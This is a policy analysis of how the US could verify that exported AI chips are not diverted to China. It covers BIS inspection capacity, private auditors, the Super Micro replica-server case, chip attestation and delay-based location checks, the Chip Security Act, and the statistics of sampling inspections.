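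More money may help with some of this. Olga Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, compared with $235 million for the year before. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists slightly less for BIS, $414.2 million, and the bill was still a committee draft on 12 November.

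If the number of checks rose in line with the staff abroad, BIS would carry out about 3,900 a year instead of 1,500, still spread over every kind of controlled export. It would also have to decide how many of those checks should be of AI chips. The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, but BIS refused. It argued that priorities and access change, and that a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks. BIS is right that a target can encourage hurried work, but without any estimate Congress can't tell whether 65 officials would be enough.

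### Private export auditors

Aarne and Grunewald propose that private companies do most of the inspecting. BIS would accredit the auditors, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one at their own expense. Each auditor would submit an audit plan for BIS to approve, carry it out, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS would penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Losing accreditation would presumably harm an auditor most, since it could then do no more of this work.

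BIS could introduce the scheme by making an audit a condition of individual licences, or by creating a licence exception that lets an importer receive chips without a licence if it uses an approved auditor. The exception would give honest companies a reason to welcome the scheme, because they would not have to apply for a licence.

The basic method would be random on-site inspection. An auditor would visit a data centre, check that the number of servers matched expectations, and examine a few of them more closely. Auditors could also develop cheaper methods. Aarne and Grunewald expect large accounting firms, testing and certification companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and manufacturers or new specialist firms to apply to be auditors. They estimate that the cost would be negligible compared with the price of the chips.

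BIS itself would need few people. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it. The number of inspections could then grow with the number of chips sold, without waiting for Congress to fund more officers. Private auditors might also gain access more easily, since an importer could agree to their visits in a contract before the chips arrive.

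The auditor's customer is the company under inspection, so an auditor who reports a client to BIS will probably lose that client and may put off others. To counter this, Aarne and Grunewald would have BIS decide who could work as an auditor and what each audit had to include, so that an importer could not simply hire someone who had agreed not to look for violations. There are precedents for such an arrangement. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information* allows agricultural exporters to pay the auditors who inspect them and states that the payment is not a conflict of interest, but it bars an exporter's own employees from the role.

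BIS's oversight would probably deal with an auditor who skips visits, but it would be less effective against one who makes every planned visit and accepts a weak explanation for 30 missing chips. Aarne and Grunewald want auditors to compete on efficiency, but a client with something to hide would pay for a quick inspection with few questions. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to importers instead of letting importers choose, or by sending its own officers to re-inspect a few sites shortly after the auditor leaves. Re-inspection would take officers' time, but a handful of surprise visits a year might be enough to worry an auditor whose business depends on accreditation.

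Letting chip manufacturers audit their own buyers seems harder to defend, because a manufacturer would have to decide whether to report customers it hoped to sell to again.

### Exporters' own visits

Exporters can already visit their customers without accreditation. They know which serial numbers they shipped, and their engineers may go to the site anyway to install or repair servers. The November rule also requires chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's words, which includes checking for ownership by companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A site visit can do part of this, although it is more useful for locating hardware than for identifying a customer's owners.

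Avellar and Grunewald would let exporters review export documents, but they leave physical inspections to BIS and accredited auditors. The exporter is a less reliable inspector because it profits from further sales, and an employee who finds a problem has to report it to colleagues who may not want to hear it. The employee may also be part of the scheme. The men charged in the Super Micro case include an executive and another senior employee.

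Even an honest exporter may inspect the wrong places. Many companies audit their distributors with a standard script, which is quick and treats everyone alike. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a commentary on compliance programmes, argues that such audits have no appreciable effect if a few bad actors are responsible for most diversion. The exporter would do better to spend the same effort on the riskiest customers, such as a new company that has ordered 2,000 chips and has no data centre to put them in. If nobody at the site can show the auditor those chips, the exporter has a warning sign that it can't legally ignore and that it can pass on to BIS as a lead.

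### What the host government controls

US officials have no power to force their way into a data centre in another country. BIS officers usually arrange their checks through the US embassy and the host government, and the host government can delay them. BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because checks on them had not been scheduled in time, according to the Senate testimony of Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official. Local authorities can also help a great deal, because they can search premises, seize goods and question staff.

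Some governments have rules that an inspector could use. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or ship them through the country. This gives Malaysian customs officers a legal reason to stop a crate of servers at the airport, regardless of the shipment's status under US law. It does not give American inspectors a right to enter Malaysian buildings, and it does not cover chips that change hands within Malaysia.

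It also creates a record outside the owner's control. If a Malaysian company says it sold 400 missing chips to a firm in Thailand, there should be a Malaysian permit for the shipment, and an inspector could ask the trade ministry whether it issued one.

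## Confirming that hardware is genuine and where it is

Permits and shipping records help an inspector trace missing servers only after someone notices they are gone. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 a smuggling ring hid its diversions by filling warehouses with thousands of replica servers. The case has increased interest in tests that identify the chip itself and in ways to estimate a chip's location without a visit.

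### The Super Micro case

The three men whom federal prosecutors in New York charged in March 2026 all worked for Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, sets out the allegations without naming Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it.

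Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say how much reached China only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when the group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers. If an eight-chip server cost about $350,000, that would be roughly 1,450 servers, or nearly 12,000 chips, about six times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

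According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which draws on the indictment, Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

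In August 2025, Super Micro audited Company-1's stock, and the group allegedly showed the auditors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment verification for December. Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice calls the December staging an attempt to pass the inspection, so the officer may not have been fooled.

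Of the defendants, only Sun has admitted anything. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, and will be sentenced in September 2027. He admitted four counts covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. A guilty plea admits the offences, but it does not establish every detail in an indictment or prove anything against the other defendants.

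Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start in November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. By October, Chang had not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

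On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a new indictment in the case in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials already suspected of passing on chips. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). New charges this close to the trial could delay it again.

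If the allegations are true, an inspector with a perfect list of serial numbers could have found every number on it in those warehouses while the real servers ran in China. The book inventory and the physical inventory would have matched, with no chips unaccounted for. An inspector therefore also has to check the hardware inside the box, because a serial number sticker doesn't prove what is there.

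It was also suspicious that large numbers of servers were still in their packaging months after delivery, which could be seen without opening a box. AI chips lose value quickly as newer models come out, so a company that has paid for thousands of servers normally wants to switch them on. The alleged false leases suggest that the group knew it would have to explain why the servers were unused.

### Attestation

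A recent AI chip contains a cryptographic key that, unlike a printed serial number, is meant never to leave the chip, and attestation relies on the key staying there.

The chip signs messages with its private key, a long number. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that a signature came from the private key, but can't use the public key to produce a signature. The manufacturer makes sure that each chip has its own private key, and keeps a list of which public key belongs to which chip. In practice it may instead give each chip a signed certificate, which does the same job as an entry on the list.

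To test a chip, the verifier generates a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chip. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature. The verifier then looks up the public key on the manufacturer's list and uses it to check the signature against the challenge. A valid signature identifies the chip that must have produced it. If the owner declared that chip at that site, the test confirms one line of the inventory.

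The verifier has to send a new challenge every time, because otherwise a recording of an old reply would pass. If each challenge is a random 256-bit number, the chance of ever repeating one is negligible.

A replica like those in the Super Micro case can't pass because it has no working chip and therefore no key to sign with. A better replica might contain a cheaper working chip, and an inspector who only looked for lights and fan noise could miss the difference. But that chip would sign with its own key, and the manufacturer's list would show that the key belongs to a different model. The inspector could also time the server on a short calculation, which would take most cheaper chips much longer than an H100.

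A chip has to be switched on to be tested. In a working data centre it usually is, and the inspector can test all eight chips in a server through the server's ordinary management software. Testing boxed stock in a warehouse is slow because someone has to unpack each server and connect it to a supply that can deliver several kilowatts. Some of the newest racks also need liquid cooling. But if every box in the warehouse held a replica, the inspector would only need to test one to discover a fake.

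Attestation also makes it less important who carries out the visit. If BIS generated the challenges and checked the replies on its own computer, the auditor on site would only relay messages. A "friendly" auditor could still overlook an empty rack or fake a photograph of a serial number, but couldn't forge a valid signature for a chip that was no longer available.

The signature identifies the chip, but not its owner, its users or the work it does. A borrowed chip is genuine and will pass the test, so the inspector still has to check that it is on the site's list. The test covers only the chips that the inspector picks, and only on the day of the visit. A broken chip can't produce a signature, so the owner has to account for it in some other way.

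The method also relies on the manufacturer's list being accurate and the keys staying secret. Someone who extracted a key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Manufacturers design the hardware to prevent extraction, which would be much harder than moving a sticker, but a verifier shouldn't assume that a state-backed buyer could never do it.

A valid reply does not show where the chip was when it sent the reply. An inspector at the server can disconnect it from other machines during the test, so that the reply has to come from the hardware in the room. A verifier who receives the same reply over the internet needs other evidence of the chip's location.

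### Timing the reply

One source of such evidence is the time the reply takes to arrive. In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. The signature is essential because without it, another computer closer to the landmark could have answered.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In a 4-millisecond round trip, a signal can travel at most about 800 kilometres, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the landmark. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is about 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

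Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier might assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which nothing can exceed.

| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

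The chip will usually be much closer than the maximum distance, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 50 kilometres from the landmark. The signal spends half a millisecond travelling there and back, and signing and network equipment add another 2 milliseconds. From the 2.5-millisecond round trip, the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 250 kilometres. These delays only increase the maximum distance, so they can't make a distant chip look near.

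The precision a verifier needs depends on how close the chip's declared location is to China. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur through fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip that answers a landmark there in 4 milliseconds could be on either side of the border, so the verifier would want a reply within about a millisecond.

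Using more landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because the timing from each one defines a circle on the map and the chip must be inside all of them. The method is still unlikely to identify a specific building. Two data centres a few kilometres apart give almost the same timings, so if a licence names one of them, an inspector has to go there to confirm that the servers are in the right one. Timing is best at showing that a chip is not in a distant country, which is more urgent to know for most export licences.

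### Nvidia's software and the cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary working version of the method for the H100. They expect that manufacturers could introduce the full version through a firmware update, a change to the software built into the chip. Unlike a feature designed into future hardware, an update could in principle also reach chips already abroad.

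Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that works on the same principle. It estimates a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with servers that Nvidia runs. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The Nvidia announcement that Avellar and Grunewald cite describes it as "opt-in" software that companies can use to manage their own chips.

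An honest data centre could use the software to show BIS or an exporter where its chips are. A company that has sold its chips to a buyer in Shenzhen will not opt in, so the software would work as a check on diversion only if BIS or the exporter made it a condition of sale. BIS would also depend on measurements by the company that sells the chips. It could reduce that dependence by running some landmark servers itself or having an accredited auditor run them.

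Cost estimates vary, but all are low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They attribute both figures to Brass and Aarne. But the summary of Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a much lower total of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. The lower figure may assume a much smaller network, since the higher figure is for use at scale.

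Even at the highest estimate, the network would cost $12.50 per chip per year if it covered the one million controlled chips that Fist and Grunewald estimated were outside the United States in 2023. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. The number of chips abroad has grown since 2023, which would lower the cost per chip.

### Silent chips and unreliable timings

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so timing its responses would not detect a diversion while it is in transit or storage between the exporter's loading dock and the data centre. Prosecutors say the Super Micro servers disappeared at this stage. The method would have recorded only that thousands of chips never came online.

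A chip's failure to respond to a location check can still be useful if someone is expecting a response. Suppose a registry shows that a Malaysian company took delivery of 1,000 chips in March, and by June 940 of them have responded to a nearby landmark server. The other 60 may be in storage, awaiting repair or in another country. The verifier can ask the company to account for them, then send an inspector to look at those 60. BIS could set a deadline for a chip's first response, perhaps 90 days after delivery, with an extension for a buyer whose building is behind schedule.

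Timings can also mislead, because anyone who controls part of the network between the chip and the landmark can influence how long messages take, and an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Added delay makes the result less informative but is easier to handle. A chip registered 20 kilometres from a landmark should be able to answer quickly, and if it repeatedly can't, the verifier has a reason to investigate. An unusually fast network is more of a problem, because it makes a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds. Limits based on the speed of light avoid this error but are less precise.

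Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a specific place, which would let a verifier know what response time to expect and notice when it changes. They also want manufacturers to put many landmark servers in and around the countries where the risk of diversion is highest. If a landmark is 30 kilometres from a data centre, a chip there can respond quickly enough to rule out most other places, but if the nearest landmark is 1,000 kilometres away, the chip could be almost anywhere in the region.

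In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, BIS would periodically ask the exporter or the end user to start a location check. It would be safer if the landmark started the checks, at times the owner can't predict. Moving a rack of servers to another country takes days, so if a chip responds from the same city several times a day, there is little chance to move it abroad between checks.

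Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as an on-site inspection, and count it as not invasive because nobody has to enter the building. The rating seems fair for chips that are online and registered. For other chips the method has nothing to measure, and they suggest using it as a first line of detection, followed by video checks or visits when something looks wrong. A routine check of a million chips might then cost less than a few hundred flights, and inspectors could spend their time on the chips that did not respond.

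### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some check of this kind. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the charges gave the effort new urgency.

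Revisions made the Chip Security Act more flexible. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips be "outfitted with" a location verification mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from July 2025, extended the deadline to one year and required only that chips be "secured by" such a mechanism. The committee's March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), keeps the one-year deadline. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to destinations of concern.

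On-site audits would satisfy this requirement, because both the July draft and the March text define a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. The July draft also lists timed replies to a landmark server, certification by a US-headquartered company that it has kept continuous control of its chips, and any other method that Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence. Commerce would decide which to accept. It could implement the bill largely through inspections that BIS and private auditors already know how to carry out, although the bill's name suggests a new feature inside the chip.

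Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic". An audit every January would meet the definition, and the owner would have the rest of the year to prepare for it. This is a weakness, but the definition allows Commerce to require audits at random times in its regulations. Commerce should also specify what an audit must include. Reading stickers in a warehouse would meet the definition, and the Super Micro case is a reason not to rely on that.

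Certification is the weakest option because the company that holds the chips vouches for them itself. It may be acceptable for large American cloud companies that run their own data centers abroad, but it would do little to detect a dishonest employee there.

Two provisions of the July draft would help BIS whichever method it chose. One would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The other would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip, and require licence holders to supply the information. This record would closely resemble the registry Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. But under the draft Commerce "may" keep the record, so it would not have to.

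The requirement would apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. A server that has been in the same Malaysian data centre since 2024, and stays there with the same owner, would seem to fall outside it. BIS would need some other authority, or the owner's consent, to extend location checks to the chips in such a server.

By December 2026 the Act's supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. According to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), the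 text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act among the three chip bills included.

The Act was not yet law at that point. Negotiators had softened at least one of the other chip bills, so details of the committee's March text may also have changed. If the President signed the bill in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

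### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" in an interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

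Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's announcement support the same conclusion. The association has a stronger case for "untested" than for "infeasible". A prototype on a few chips with cooperative owners provides little evidence of how often a network of landmark servers would raise false alarms across a million chips, some with owners trying to deceive it. A trial in one or two countries would help settle this before the requirement took effect everywhere.

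Security is the more serious concern. Software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that runs it. Data centres hold valuable models and customers' private data, so even a small added risk matters. Some buyers also fear that location checks are a first step towards a kill switch that would let a manufacturer or the US government disable chips remotely. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would make chips easier for hackers to attack.

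A location check does not need that kind of power over the chip, which only receives a number, signs it and returns the signature. The chip never has to accept a command or disclose what it is computing. Avellar and Grunewald want the component that holds the key to have only a limited interface with the rest of the chip, so that a fault in one is less likely to spread to the other. An operator could add protection by sending the messages through a single gateway that blocks everything else. This would add a little delay, which would matter more in Hanoi than in Kuala Lumpur.

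The July 2025 draft addresses the same fears. It states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require kill switches, mechanisms that stop a chip from working outside a set area, or anything that undermines the chip's cybersecurity. It also does not direct Commerce to require location hardware. However, the draft does not forbid Commerce to ask for any of these features, so a buyer in Malaysia might reasonably want a firmer promise.

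Foreign buyers may also dislike reporting to an American server, and some could turn to other suppliers. They would reveal little more than they already do, since a licence application names the end user and a timed reply adds only the chip's approximate region. The draft suggests that, in return, reliable checks could allow larger and faster shipments to countries that the United States now treats with caution. Whether buyers accept this will depend on whether BIS approves their licences faster.

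Some data centres will have a good reason to refuse remote timing checks. A bank or a defence ministry may keep its servers on a network with no outside connection, so a landmark server can't reach the chips to time them. Such an operator could accept on-site audits instead, in which an inspector brings the challenges and tests the chips in person.

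## How many inspections are enough

Whether inspectors visit the chips or owners mail them to an embassy, BIS could check only a tiny share of the controlled chips abroad. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a small share is probably enough, because training a leading model takes so many chips. This is true if diverted chips make up a large enough fraction of the chips BIS chooses from.

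### The sampling formula

Suppose a registry lists S chips, and N of them are no longer where they should be. BIS picks one entry at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is missing is N/S, so the chance that it is there is 1 − N/S. If BIS picks n chips, the chance that all of them are there is 1 − N/S multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability p is the chance that at least one is missing:

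p = 1 − (1 − N/S)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of checks BIS needs, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 CNAS paper applies this formula to a stock of one million chips, with a 90% probability of detecting a loss of 10,000, roughly the size of a large AI training cluster. The missing share is 0.01, so n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = −2.303 / −0.01005, or about 230 checks. For the same assurance every six months, BIS would need about 460 checks a year, which the paper rounds up to 500, or one chip in 2,000.

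If the stock grows to 10 million and BIS still wants to detect a loss of 10,000, the share missing falls to 0.001 and the number of checks rises to about 2,300 per six months. If the loss grew with the stock, to 100,000 chips, 230 checks would again be enough. What matters is the share missing, and the size of the stock makes almost no difference by itself. An inspector needs about 70 checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 32 chips are missing from a site that should hold 1,000, and about 70 to notice that 32,000 are missing from a million. (The formula assumes that BIS could pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the work at a small site. The exact figure for the 1,000 chips is 69 instead of 71.)

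When losses are small, a 90% chance of detection takes about 2.3 × S/N checks, 95% takes about 3 × S/N, and 99% takes about 4.6 × S/N. Going from 90% to 99% therefore only doubles the number of checks.

The 90% chance of detection in the CNAS example assumes the chips are already missing when the six months begin. CNAS would have BIS pick a new batch every two weeks, or about 18 chips at a time. If a smuggler removed the 10,000 chips steadily over the six months, an average of 5,000 would be missing when BIS made its picks, and the chance of detection by the end would be about 68%. Because the chips would stay missing, another six months of inspections would raise the chance to about 97%.

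### Chips that an inspector fails to recognise

The formula so far assumes that an inspector who asks for a missing chip always realises that it is missing. The alleged staging in the Super Micro case is a reason to doubt this. Let q be the chance that an inspector recognises a missing or substituted chip. Each check then reveals the diversion with probability qN/S, and the formula becomes:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qN/S)

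If q is 0.5, the first example needs about 460 checks per six months instead of 230. If q is 0.1, it needs about 2,300, the same number it would need if the stock were ten times larger.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, derives a similar formula for detecting prohibited training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and inspectors would look for these snapshots on a random sample of chips. Because a chip used in a run might not have saved a snapshot in time, Shavit multiplies the share of chips used in the run by the chance that such a chip saved one. That chance is about 95% if chips save a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspection period is 30 days. Under this scheme, inspectors would need 243 checks for a 90% chance of catching a run that used 10 of an owner's 1,000 H100s for a year. The formula above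 gives almost the same number when q is 0.95.

Nobody seems to have measured q for AI chips, but audits in other fields suggest that it can be well below 1. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. One case isn't enough to estimate q, but it shows that auditors can miss serious problems.

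Extra checks make up for a low q only if the inspector's mistakes are independent, so that a replica that fools the inspector in one rack might not fool them in the next. But a smuggler who has found a good trick will use it on every missing server. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspector's whole method fails, perhaps because the inspector only reads stickers and the smuggler has moved them all. Then 460 checks give a detection probability of just under 50%, and even 46,000 checks would not raise it above 50%. BIS would do better to spend the money for extra checks on a few attestation tests.

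### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose BIS checks 300 randomly chosen chips and finds all of them. If 1% of the stock were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). BIS can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the stock is missing. As a shortcut, when every checked chip is found, dividing 3 by the number checked gives the largest share that could plausibly be missing.

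One percent is 10,000 chips in a stock of one million and 100,000 in a stock of 10 million. The larger figure is nearly fifty times the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3, yet BIS could truthfully report 300 clean inspections while missing a loss of almost that size. If q were only 0.5, the limit would double to 200,000. To rule out a loss of 2,048 chips from a stock of 10 million, BIS would need about 14,600 clean inspections, even with perfect inspectors.

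The 95% is the chance that a sample of this size would reveal a 1% loss, not the probability that no loss has occurred. That probability also depends on what BIS already had reason to believe. If BIS initially thought it equally likely that 1% of the chips were missing and that none were, 300 clean checks would reduce the probability of a loss to about 5%. If informants or Chinese black-market prices had already made it 90% sure of the loss, the probability after those checks would still be about 31%.

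Checks that never take place also affect the result. BIS never carried out 23 of the checks it had selected in China and Hong Kong, or 3.6%. At that rate, about 11 chips in a sample of 300 would go uninspected. If BIS left them out and reported 289 clean checks, it would be assuming that those 11 were no more likely to be missing than the others. But a check may fall through because the owner has something to hide. It is safer to count the 11 chips as possibly missing until somebody has seen them, which means the sample isn't clean.

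BIS currently aims its checks at risky shipments, so they don't allow this kind of inference. They are also rare: the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one per 10,000. CNAS's proposed rate is about five times as high, but the comparison is rough because one export may contain many chips and most exports contain no controlled chips.

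### Sampling chips and sampling sites

The formula treats every check as a separate random pick from the whole registry. This works well for return requests, since posting 230 chips from 230 places costs about the same as posting them from one. It works less well for visits, because an inspector who has flown to Kuala Lumpur can check another 20 chips in the same hall in little extra time.

But if one chip in a data centre is missing, others there are more likely to be missing too. Suppose one million chips sit in 200 data centres of 5,000 chips each, and 10,000 are missing. Four dishonest operators may each have sold half of their chips, or every data centre may have lost 50. The table gives the detection probability of three inspection plans, assuming that inspectors can always tell when a chip they ask to see is missing.

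| Inspection plan | Data centres involved | Four centres each lose 2,500 chips | Every centre loses 50 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 chips picked from the whole registry | About 137 | 90% | 90% |
| 23 chips at each of 10 random centres | 10 | 19% | 90% |
| 5 chips at each of 87 random centres | 87 | 89% | 99% |

The second plan checks as many chips as the first and avoids most of the travel, but it will probably miss the four dishonest operators because inspectors won't visit their sites. If BIS expects a few owners to account for most diversion, it should visit many sites and check a handful of chips at each.

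The available evidence suggests that smuggling is often concentrated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips were diverted. But if they were missing, an inspector who asked to see five chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have had a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

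Those serial numbers have to come from a list of what the company bought. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* describes how a smuggler might set up a real cloud company in Southeast Asia, send about 80% of its chips to China and rent out the rest to ordinary customers. An inspector who picked three entries at random from the purchase records would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip, while one who picked servers from the racks would find only genuine, working chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also proposes starting from the list, in what it calls diversion detection inspections.

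A site visit also includes a full server count, which the table leaves out. That count will probably catch a smuggler who has left empty racks, even if the sample misses them. The sample matters most when something else has been put in the missing server's place.

### The 2023 and 2026 estimates

Three publications estimate how many inspections AI chips would need and what they would cost. In July 2023, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim) proposed 5,000 inspections a year, for under $5 million, to give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips to build a supercomputer. The CNAS paper, published that October, gave a rate of one chip in 2,000 and a cost of about $11 million. In 2026, Aarne and Grunewald estimated that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% probability of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months,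 provided inspectors went more often to sites with more chips. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips.

An inspection in the 2026 estimate must mean a visit to a site, because if each inspection covered a single chip, 70 a month would give any one of a million chips only a 0.04% chance of being inspected in six months. The working paper's summary gives the result but not the model, so the following calculation is a reconstruction. Suppose the million chips are divided equally among 140 sites, about 7,100 at each, and auditors choose a site at random for every visit. The chance that all 420 visits in six months miss a particular site is (139/140)^420, or about 5%. A chip at that site would therefore have about a 95% chance of being covered by a visit within six months, which matches the estimate.

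Choosing sites at random takes many visits in this model, because auditors return to some sites several times before they reach others. If they never repeated a site within the six months, the same 420 visits could cover about 440 sites with the same probability. But then an operator would know after each visit that auditors would not return to that site for months.

The 95% also depends on what auditors do during a visit. A visit covering 7,100 chips involves about 890 eight-chip servers. An auditor who counts them all will notice a gap where one has been removed. If a replica has taken its place and the auditor tests 20 servers at random, the chance of finding it is about 2%. If replicas have replaced half the servers, testing five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. The estimate is therefore best read as the probability of a visit, and as a probability of detection only when the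 diversion is large or leaves a visible gap.

| Estimate | Inspections a year | Aim | Annual cost | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 5,000 | Over 90% confidence of no supercomputer-scale smuggling | Under $5 million | Under $1,000 |
| CNAS, one million chips | 500 chips | 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips within six months | $10.9 million | About $22,000 |
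| CNAS, 10 million chips | 5,000 chips | The same | $11.8 million | About $2,400 |
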